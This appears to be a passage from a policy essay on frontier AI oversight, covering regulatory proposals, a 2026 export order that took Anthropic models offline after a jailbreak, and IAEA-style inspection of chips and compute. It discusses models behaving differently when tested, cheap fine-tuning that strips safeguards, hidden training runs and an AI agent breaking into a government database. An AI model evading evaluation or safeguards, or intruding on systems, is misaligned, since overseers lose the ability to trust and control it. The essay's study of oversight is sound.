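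The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain this power. The agency might have to sue for every remedy, with a faster process for imminent dangers, and it might not be allowed to act on its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat models of equal ability alike.

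The first three violations are a sensible basis for enforcement because a court can check them. A court can establish that an evaluator had only four days with a model much more easily than it can establish that the model could cause a disaster. The fourth depends heavily on the evaluator. Under the strictest version of the plan, an agency that learned of a danger from an intelligence service could do nothing about it if the evaluator's report was reassuring, so a developer that found a lenient evaluator would partly block the agency from acting. Anthropic suggests random assignment and pooled funding to prevent this, but only as options. A law that gives evaluators this much influence should make both compulsory, given how much auditors in Gujarat misreported when factories chose and paid them.

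Anthropic has an interest in rules that resemble what it already does, but its plan would expose it to real penalties. OpenAI published a weaker proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation that would cover more than model releases. It would require developers to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Critics object that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, Common Dreams reported. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want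 to ban superintelligent AI.

### The export order of June 2026

In June, the US government got two models taken offline much faster than any of these proposals could. Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safety filters of Anthropic's Fable 5, known as a "jailbreak". Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow flaw did not justify withdrawing them.

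At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the effect a global kill switch.

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. Rozenshtein doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an "export", since the model never leaves the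 company's servers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law did not cover it.

Anthropic obeyed anyway, and the deterrence condition helps explain why. A wilful breach of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so executives risked much more than a fine. The government could also see at once whether the models were still online. With p close to 1 and L that large, obeying even a doubtful order was safer than defying it.

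The decision-making behind the order was much weaker. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger and that the company had received only verbal evidence. David Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said it exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. No neutral body examined the evidence and decided between the two accounts.

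It was also unclear what Anthropic had to do to end the ban. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible. After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies and public bodies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases, according to *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026). Anthropic also said it had blocked the original jailbreak.

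The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the order. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Later that month, OpenAI limited a new model to vetted customers at the White House's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. But because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was made for security or political reasons.

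Whether the cutoff was a mistake or a precaution, it harmed users who had done nothing wrong. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued the government because its developers in Canada had lost access. Five Democratic senators warned that foreign customers might switch to freely downloadable Chinese models if access to American ones could be cut off without explanation, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

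### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and have an independent committee of directors make sure problems get fixed.

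The Accord is not legally binding, as the National Law Review explains, though Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for no penalties or supervising agency, and it does not define an independent auditor or require anyone to publish an audit. If a company's committee ordered a 30-day withdrawal and the company's managers refused, the public might never find out.

The companies nevertheless made a public promise. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them as saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Consumer law can apply to voluntary promises. The FTC has repeatedly taken action against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for protecting data sent from Europe to the United States.

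The FTC would find it hardest to win a case based on the Accord's vaguest words, because a company could defend almost any controls as "robust". The promise of an independent evaluator is more specific, so a company that falsely told customers it had one would have a much weaker defense. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. The Accord helps a little because it presents the commitments as a way to build trust with customers and the public.

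The FTC may not want to sue companies over a pledge the president signed with them, though a state attorney general might be more willing. Even a successful case would probably require a company only to hire the evaluator or stop advertising one. It would not give the evaluator the power to withdraw a model.

### Safeguards for a power to block

The export order helps show what a better law would need. An agency that blocks a model should state in writing the danger, the evidence for it and the fix that would end the order. It can put dangerous details in a secret annex for the developer and the court. In the hypothetical case, the board could require the developer to stop nine out of ten attempts from a fixed set of attacks. The developer could meet that condition or show that it was unreasonable, whereas no developer could meet a demand for perfect safeguards.

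An appeal has to be quick, since a court that takes two months to hear a challenge to a 30-day order will rule after the order has expired. The law could require a hearing within five days. It should also specify whether the model stays offline during the appeal. Keeping it offline is sensible if the alleged harm is irreversible, such as help with a biological weapon, but less so if the developer can limit the damage by monitoring users.

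Some dangers require action in less than five days. An emergency order could take effect at once but expire after a week unless a court confirmed it, much as Anthropic proposes for provisional remedies. This deadline would force the government to produce its evidence. Renewals would need a limit so that the agency could not turn one emergency order into a permanent ban.

Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from officials who never answer, but it could also let a dangerous model through if the agency is short of staff. A fairer rule would pause the review period while the developer owed the agency documents, and let the agency ask a court for more time.

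Partial measures would make every order less risky. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government uses blunt remedies because it lacks proportionate ones. An agency could first order a developer to block one kind of request, then to restrict the model to vetted users, and to withdraw it completely only if those steps failed. The return of Mythos 5 to about 100 organisations shows that a restricted release is practical.

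None of this would fully prevent political abuse. A rule that models of equal ability get equal treatment helps only if someone outside the government can compare the decisions. The agency should therefore publish its approvals as well as its refusals, and officials who negotiate contracts with a developer should have no part in ruling on its models. The agency could also favour a company by ignoring its violations indefinitely, because Anthropic's plan says only that the agency "may" pursue remedies. Letting an oversight board or a state attorney general ask a court to make the agency decide would reduce this risk, though it would also lead to more lawsuits.

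### Models that no order can recall

All these powers work best on a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Open-source developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone with enough computing power can often retrain a downloaded copy to remove its safeguards.

If the invented model had public weights, the developer could obey the 30-day order by taking down its own copy, but the thousands of copies already on other people's computers would keep working. The developer could cancel users' licences to run the model, but it would not know who most of the users were, and a criminal planning a cyberattack would be unlikely to comply.

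An order could still reduce the harm. Download sites could remove the weights so that fewer new users got them. The most capable open models need expensive hardware, so cloud companies could stop many customers from running them. Governments can also control their own purchases. One of Gottheimer's other bills would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from US government devices. These measures would inconvenience honest users more than determined attackers, who need only one copy.

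A board therefore has to decide before the developer publishes the model's weights. The deterrence condition changes too, because a fine after publication can discourage the next developer but cannot undo the release. The board could require a 90-day trial in which the developer offers the model only through its own servers while outsiders try to misuse it. It would approve publication only if they found nothing seriously dangerous. The trial would delay useful research, and it could still miss an ability that someone discovers a year later. It would also do nothing about stolen weights, or weights that a developer publishes in a country where the board has no authority.

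## How the IAEA inspects, and what an AI agency could inspect

Several proposals add an international inspectorate, usually modelled on the IAEA, to cover models that developers train or publish abroad. The IAEA has fewer powers than its reputation suggests. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, compare the result with what a country has declared, and report any difference, but governments decide how to respond.

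### Members, money and permission to inspect

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, came into force in 1957. It tasked the agency with helping countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checking that they do not use that help to make weapons. About 180 member states fund its regular budget of somewhat more than €400 million a year, mostly in proportion to national income, and the United States pays about a quarter. More than a third of the budget goes to safeguards, the agency's checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A member that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote, but the agency cannot force it to pay.

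The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors makes the main decisions on safeguards. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of the countries, mainly those with advanced nuclear industries, and the annual conference of all IAEA members elects the other 22. No country has a veto. But governors are diplomats who vote as their governments instruct, and a state accused of a breach may have allies on the Board or be a member itself.

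A country must have a safeguards agreement before the IAEA can inspect it; joining the agency is not enough. According to IAEA figures, 191 states had such an agreement by mid-2025. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have voluntary agreements and choose which facilities to open to inspection.

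The Additional Protocol is an optional extra agreement, in force in 144 states at the same date. It requires a state to also describe work that involves no nuclear material, such as making parts for uranium enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. The Protocol helps them find out whether a state left anything out of its declaration, while a comprehensive agreement mainly helps them check that the declaration is correct.

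With both agreements in force, the agency can reach what it calls a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. In a 2026 statement to the Board, the EU counted 75 states with this conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. Establishing that something is absent can take years, even in a country that cooperates.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

A state first sends the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility, including where material enters, moves and leaves. It then sends regular accounts of that material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 750 kg. It should have 350 kg left, but the operator measures only 347 kg.

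Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = 300 + 800 − 750 − 347 = 3 kg

Inspectors judge whether a gap matters by comparing it with the "significant quantity". The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kg, so a gap of 3 kg is well below it.

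But if the plant can measure the 800 kg it receives only to within 1%, the error could be 8 kg, which is enough for a bomb. Someone could steal that much without making the accounts look unusual. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers, install cameras and measure items chosen at random.

Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief would have to empty four of them to get a significant quantity. If an inspector measures 100 containers at random, the chance of including an empty one is 94%. If the inspector measures only 20, the chance is 35%. According to the glossary, a state might also replace stolen items with dummies, forge its records or borrow material from another facility while inspectors are in the building. Inspectors therefore use radiation detectors, send samples to laboratories and wipe surfaces for traces of material that should not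 be there.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. An older edition of the IAEA glossary defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The last column gives the agency's traditional goals, which it can relax for states with the broader conclusion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
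|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

By these figures, a state that had everything else ready could make bomb parts from stolen metal before a monthly check discovered the theft. The significant quantity is also looser than many people assume. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that it is not the minimum needed for a weapon, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which would be expensive for an agency that Moore considers chronically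 underfunded. At 4 kg, a thief in the invented store would need to empty only two containers, and the inspector would have to measure about 150 to keep the same chance of catching the theft.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year, at over 1,400 facilities and other locations (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). That is an average of about ten days per location.

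### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the Board. The Board can find the state in "non-compliance", tell it to correct the breach, and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency can also withdraw its technical help. It cannot fine a state, block its trade or enter a building by force. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and each of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto them.

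#### Iraq

Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while the IAEA was inspecting it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the original inspection system concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War forced Iraq to accept inspectors with special powers from the Security Council. They uncovered its enrichment programme, part of which was on the same site as buildings that inspectors had visited for years.

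Governments agreed to strengthen the rules in response to the failure, and the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Baker notes that the agency still relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. An AI inspectorate would probably need such tips too, and they would come from governments with their own AI companies to protect.

#### North Korea

The accounting worked in North Korea. The country declared its plutonium in 1992, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a "special inspection", a visit outside the routine, at two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council, which called for cooperation but imposed no sanctions.

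A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme. The country expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's tasks.

#### Iran

The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, and imposed sanctions when it did not. The Council suspended the sanctions under a 2015 deal that limited Iran's programme.

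The 2015 Iran deal included a procedure, known as "snapback", that prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. According to a UN account of a Security Council debate in March 2026, any country in the deal could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

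By then the inspectors had lost most of their access. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. Another war began in February 2026. Since then, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

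Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters story, reported that the agency believes over 200 kg remains at one site but cannot check. In its report of 13 November, covered in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. By then, inspectors had been unable to track the stockpile for about 18 months, although the traditional goal is to check such material every month.

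Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reported that Iran, Russia and China want an end to attacks and threats before inspections fully resume. The danger is real, but it does not explain why inspectors cannot visit undamaged facilities or why Iran has not reported on its uranium stock. An American diplomat pointed out that IAEA inspectors had kept working throughout the war in Ukraine, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

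On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China voted against, and eight days later they vetoed an extension for the experts who were supposed to monitor the restored sanctions. They reject the snapback and say the sanctions expired for good in October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported that the Council's Iran sanctions committee had no chair and could not work. Russia had ended UN monitoring of the North Korean sanctions with a similar veto in 2024.

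Snapback kept a veto from blocking the sanctions, but other countries still have to stop the banned shipments and freeze the money. An AI agency could similarly let a country's certificate lapse automatically if it refused inspectors. The lapse would hurt the country only if others stopped selling it chips or buying its AI products.

### Chips in place of nuclear material

An AI inspectorate would need something to count. The table sets out the nearest equivalents to the main parts of nuclear safeguards.

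| Nuclear safeguards | Nearest AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and uranium | Specialised chips and data centres | The same chips do harmless work |
| Significant quantity | A threshold for training compute | The same ability needs less compute each year |
| Measuring a random sample | Testing models | A model may behave differently in a test |
| Special inspection | Inspecting a whole laboratory | It takes many skilled people and exposes secrets |

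Chips are the easiest ingredient of a frontier model to count. Data and research ideas can be emailed, but training takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. These chips are concentrated in a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China about 15%. An agency that both countries admitted could cover roughly 90% of it. In the nuclear system, those two countries choose which of their facilities to open to inspectors.

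Inspection could start with a declaration, as it does for plutonium, in which each country lists its large data centres and the serial numbers of the chips inside. Inspectors would check randomly chosen racks against the list, and the list against manufacturers' sales records. In 2023, Baker roughly calculated that such inspections would cost states about as much as nuclear ones, or less. Data centres have grown far larger by 2026, and Baker assumed that somebody would first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets.

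Secrecy may be less of an obstacle than developers expect. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

Inspectors who confirmed that no chips were missing from a rack would still know little about what the chips were doing. Plutonium cannot be used in a bomb while it is in a reactor, but a chip that answers customers' questions in the morning can train a new model in the afternoon. Inspectors would have to account for how the chips are used over time as well as where they are.

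### Training compute in place of the significant quantity

Proposed thresholds are usually based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

Suppose an agency wants to detect any training run of 10²⁶ operations, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves only 40% of that in practice. A "chip-day" is one chip working for one day (86,400 seconds).

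Chip-days = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

A developer could do this with about 29,000 chips in 100 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company or a satellite.

But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the same ability needs a third as much computing after one year and a ninth after two, even if chips don't improve.

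| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 13 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 1.5 MW |

By the third year, training a model with this ability would take less compute than the EU's threshold, and the hardware would fit in a modest building. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen in this way, and the IAEA still uses the quantities it published in 1980. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would cover a growing number of harmless projects and require more inspectors, much as halving the significant quantity would for the IAEA.

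Timing inspections is also harder, because a developer with 100,000 of these chips could finish the original run in 29 days, and one with a million could do it in about three. An inspector who visited monthly might never see the run happening, so the agency would need records that the developer could not alter between visits.

Inspectors would also face the plutonium plant's problem with measurement error at large developers. Over 100 days, 100,000 chips provide 10 million chip-days. If inspectors cannot explain 5% of that time, the gap is 500,000 chip-days, about a sixth of what a 10²⁶ run needs. For a developer with a million chips, the same 5% is 5 million chip-days, more than enough to hide the whole run. Inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of that developer's chip time to rule out a secret run.

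### What inspectors can check now and what needs new hardware

Inspectors could already count chips, compare electricity use with a developer's account of its work, read data centre logs, and interview staff. The logs are the weak point, because the developer controls the computers that write them.

Inspectors could check a log by repeating part of the work. Baker builds on research by Yonadav Shavit, who proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the run, and they would redo a small part of it to see whether the result matched the fingerprint. This could expose a false record without repeating months of training, but it requires chips that reliably save the fingerprints, and it would not detect undeclared chips.

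Some recent chips can already run programs in a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, and produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. Gomes proposes combining this with FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a more ambitious design that would put a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip. The processor could log training runs and limit any workload that lacked an attestation. An agency could then enforce a rule on the chip itself without reading the developer's code.

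Manufacturers would have to build FlexHEG into new chips, and the old ones would keep working for years. Gomes accepts that older hardware, the number of chips to check and users' civil liberties are problems for the transition. A processor that can stop a forbidden training run could also let a government watch or switch off computers it dislikes, so someone would have to oversee whoever held the keys.

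Old and smuggled chips would become more useful as training methods improved. Gomes describes a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips before the US Justice Department broke it up in 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,300 chips. They would take around 18 months to complete the original 10²⁶ run, but with the training methods available two years later, they could get the same result in two months.

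Baker advises starting with a limited system that can grow. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all the nuclear facilities in a state. A first AI agreement might cover only the largest data centres, provided inspectors had the authority to widen their search.

### Evaluations in place of sampling

Counting chips can show that someone trained a powerful model, but not whether the model is dangerous. To learn that, inspectors would have to test the model on a sample of the millions of things a user might ask, then infer how it would respond to the rest.

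The calculation for the plutonium store assumed that measuring an empty container would always show it was empty. If each measurement missed an empty container half the time, the chance of catching the thief would fall from 94% to about 68%. More measurements would raise it again. More tests would help much less with an AI model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, because each new test would fail for the same reason.

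Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that this makes oversight of frontier AI different in kind from oversight of simpler systems. A court could properly check a secret sentencing formula if the company had to disclose it, but even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem if the model adjusts its behaviour under evaluation. Rost offers the wider pattern as a hypothesis from six cases, and it may be too pessimistic about what access can do. Inspectors can use logs to see what the model did for real customers, when there was no test to recognise. They can also test versions saved earlier in training to see whether the model's behaviour changed once it learned to recognise tests.

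### Inspecting a whole laboratory

The IAEA has gradually moved from judging each facility separately to judging a country as a whole. Its analysts work out the routes a state could take to get a bomb. In an example from the glossary, a state takes used fuel from a declared store, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at a hidden site. Inspectors plan their checks so that they have a chance of noticing some step along the way.

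A developer could build a secret model in a similar way. It could declare that a group of chips serves customers, use some of them for training at night, and let only its own researchers use the new model. An inspector would not discover the model by counting the chips in the data centre or testing the public model.

Inspectors could expose this by comparing the developer's records with one another. Suppose a data centre draws 40 megawatts day and night, although customer traffic halves for eight hours each night. The unexplained 20 megawatts could run about 14,000 chips, or nearly 4,800 chip-days a night. At that rate the 10²⁶ run would take about 600 nights, but training a model of the same ability a year later would take only about 200. Inspectors would ask what the chips were doing and check the explanation against the logs, the list of saved models and separate interviews with engineers.

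An inspection of the whole laboratory would also cover things that counting chips cannot measure, such as a new training method that makes the agency's threshold out of date, or a model that the company uses internally and never releases. It could examine who can copy the weights and whether staff act on warnings from their own monitoring.

This would take far more labour than counting chips. METR has six people working inside Anthropic. If each person worked 220 days a year, similar teams at ten developers would spend about 13,000 days a year on site, nearly as many as IAEA inspectors spent in the field worldwide last year.

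An AI agency should make these inspections routine from the start. The IAEA has invoked special inspections only twice, in Romania, whose government had asked for one, and in North Korea, where the attempt failed. Because they are so rare, requesting one amounts to an accusation, and a government may refuse out of pride even if it has little to hide. The Additional Protocol reduced this problem by making short-notice visits an ordinary part of the agreement. A laboratory that expected several unannounced visits a year would have less reason to treat one as an insult, and a refusal would stand out more.

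### What would escape inspection

Material accounting can detect the theft of plutonium because the stolen material is missing from the inventory. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors couldn't detect the theft by taking inventory. The weights of a very large model might take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. Inspectors could still check how well a developer guards its weights.

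Fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further) is almost as hard to detect. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on ten million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one chip can do in about three hours. The 10²⁶ run takes around 24 million times as many. Removing a model's safeguards can take even fewer. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised them with ten examples for under $0.20. The European Commission's guidelines put duties on people who modify a model only if the change is significant, so cheap but dangerous changes can fall outside them.

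Small models escape inspection for a similar reason. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold. Free software now runs capable models on home computers, and no agency could inspect them all. At most, an agency could test a model before the developer publishes it and estimate what people might do with it after a little more training.

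Keeping the weights private does not prevent harmful fine-tuning either, since the ten-example attack also worked on a closed OpenAI model that customers could pay to fine-tune. But OpenAI could see those requests, refuse them and keep a record for inspectors, whereas nobody keeps such a record when someone fine-tunes a copy on a private computer.

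## The case for and against an international AI agency

No international inspectorate for AI exists, and only governments can create one. People who propose one usually compare it to the IAEA, but some want inspectors who could restrict the release of a model, while others want little more than a place where governments can meet in an emergency.

### The proposals

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert. They wanted an authority that could inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how widely a developer deployed its model. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported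 the idea. He pointed out that only the UN's member states could create such a body.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a fuller scheme built around the supply of chips. It starts with national governments, which would make developers report large training runs and might later have to approve them. An International AI Agency would align these national systems, monitor them, and eventually try out audits of data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies might also train frontier models jointly. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades.

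OpenAI returned to the idea in June 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. A month later, Altman used a Financial Times article to propose a forum led by the United States. American leadership might make the forum easier to start, since most frontier developers are American, but it would give China a reason to stay out.

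In September 2026, Robinson and Üzümcü argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that inspects for chemical weapons. As chair of The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson had earlier called for "binding, globally agreed regulations".

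Four days after that essay, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the proposal with the most government support. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

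Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews. Stubb told Politico that he would also prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody rejected the idea just because the UN was involved, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

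In December Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed a weaker but quicker alternative in Foreign Affairs. The body he describes would judge countries rather than inspect companies (Trager, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would inspect developers | What could happen after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2023 | The agency | The agency restricts the developer's models |
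| Belfield, 2024 | National regulators, with agency audits of data centres later | The developer's country loses access to advanced chips |
| Norwegian and Finnish call, 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Trager, 2026 | National regulators | Other countries restrict trade in AI products and chips |

Neither OpenAI's founders nor the Norwegian and Finnish leaders explained who would pay for the agency. With the IAEA's regular budget, a little over €400 million a year, it would cost very little compared with a frontier data centre. But the way governments split the bill would affect which of them could threaten the agency by withholding money. The United States would owe about €100 million if governments paid roughly by national income, as they do at the IAEA, and about €300 million if they paid by their share of the world's AI computing power. In the second case, it could close most of the agency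 by not paying.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for a strong agency depends on six claims:

1. The dangers of AI cross borders.
2. Inspectors can measure something that tracks those dangers.
3. The United States and China would consent.
4. Inspection is worth having even if the inspectors cannot punish anyone.
5. One agency would do better than several.
6. Nobody would capture the agency or abuse its power.

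#### Dangers that cross borders

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australians had no say in how an American company tested its agents. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed the Norwegian and Finnish call because such risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

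However, a danger that crosses borders does not always require a global agency. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, argues that governments have lost control of the companies, not the technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he warned that a worldwide treaty would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. The European Union and the United States could act sooner by enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion and threatening executives with prison. This is a good objection, because a strict and properly enforced American law would also protect Australians.

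A government may not count harm to foreigners. Suppose releasing a model would cause $100 billion of damage on average, spread across the world in proportion to national income, and delaying it would cost the developer's home country $40 billion. If that country is the United States, which has about a quarter of world income, it would bear about $25 billion of the damage. A government that considered only its own citizens would allow the release, although the world as a whole would lose a net $60 billion.

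The same calculation gives a different result for a catastrophe. If the expected damage were $1 trillion, the American share would be $250 billion, and the United States would have ample reason to delay the model out of self-interest. Its main worry would be that a rival country would go ahead. For the worst dangers, an agency would be useful mostly because it could reassure each government that the others were holding back too.

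#### Something to measure

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) points out that the dangers of nuclear weapons were known and quantifiable from early on. Governments had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The AI break-ins of 2026 have given governments real incidents to discuss, but nobody can use them to calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

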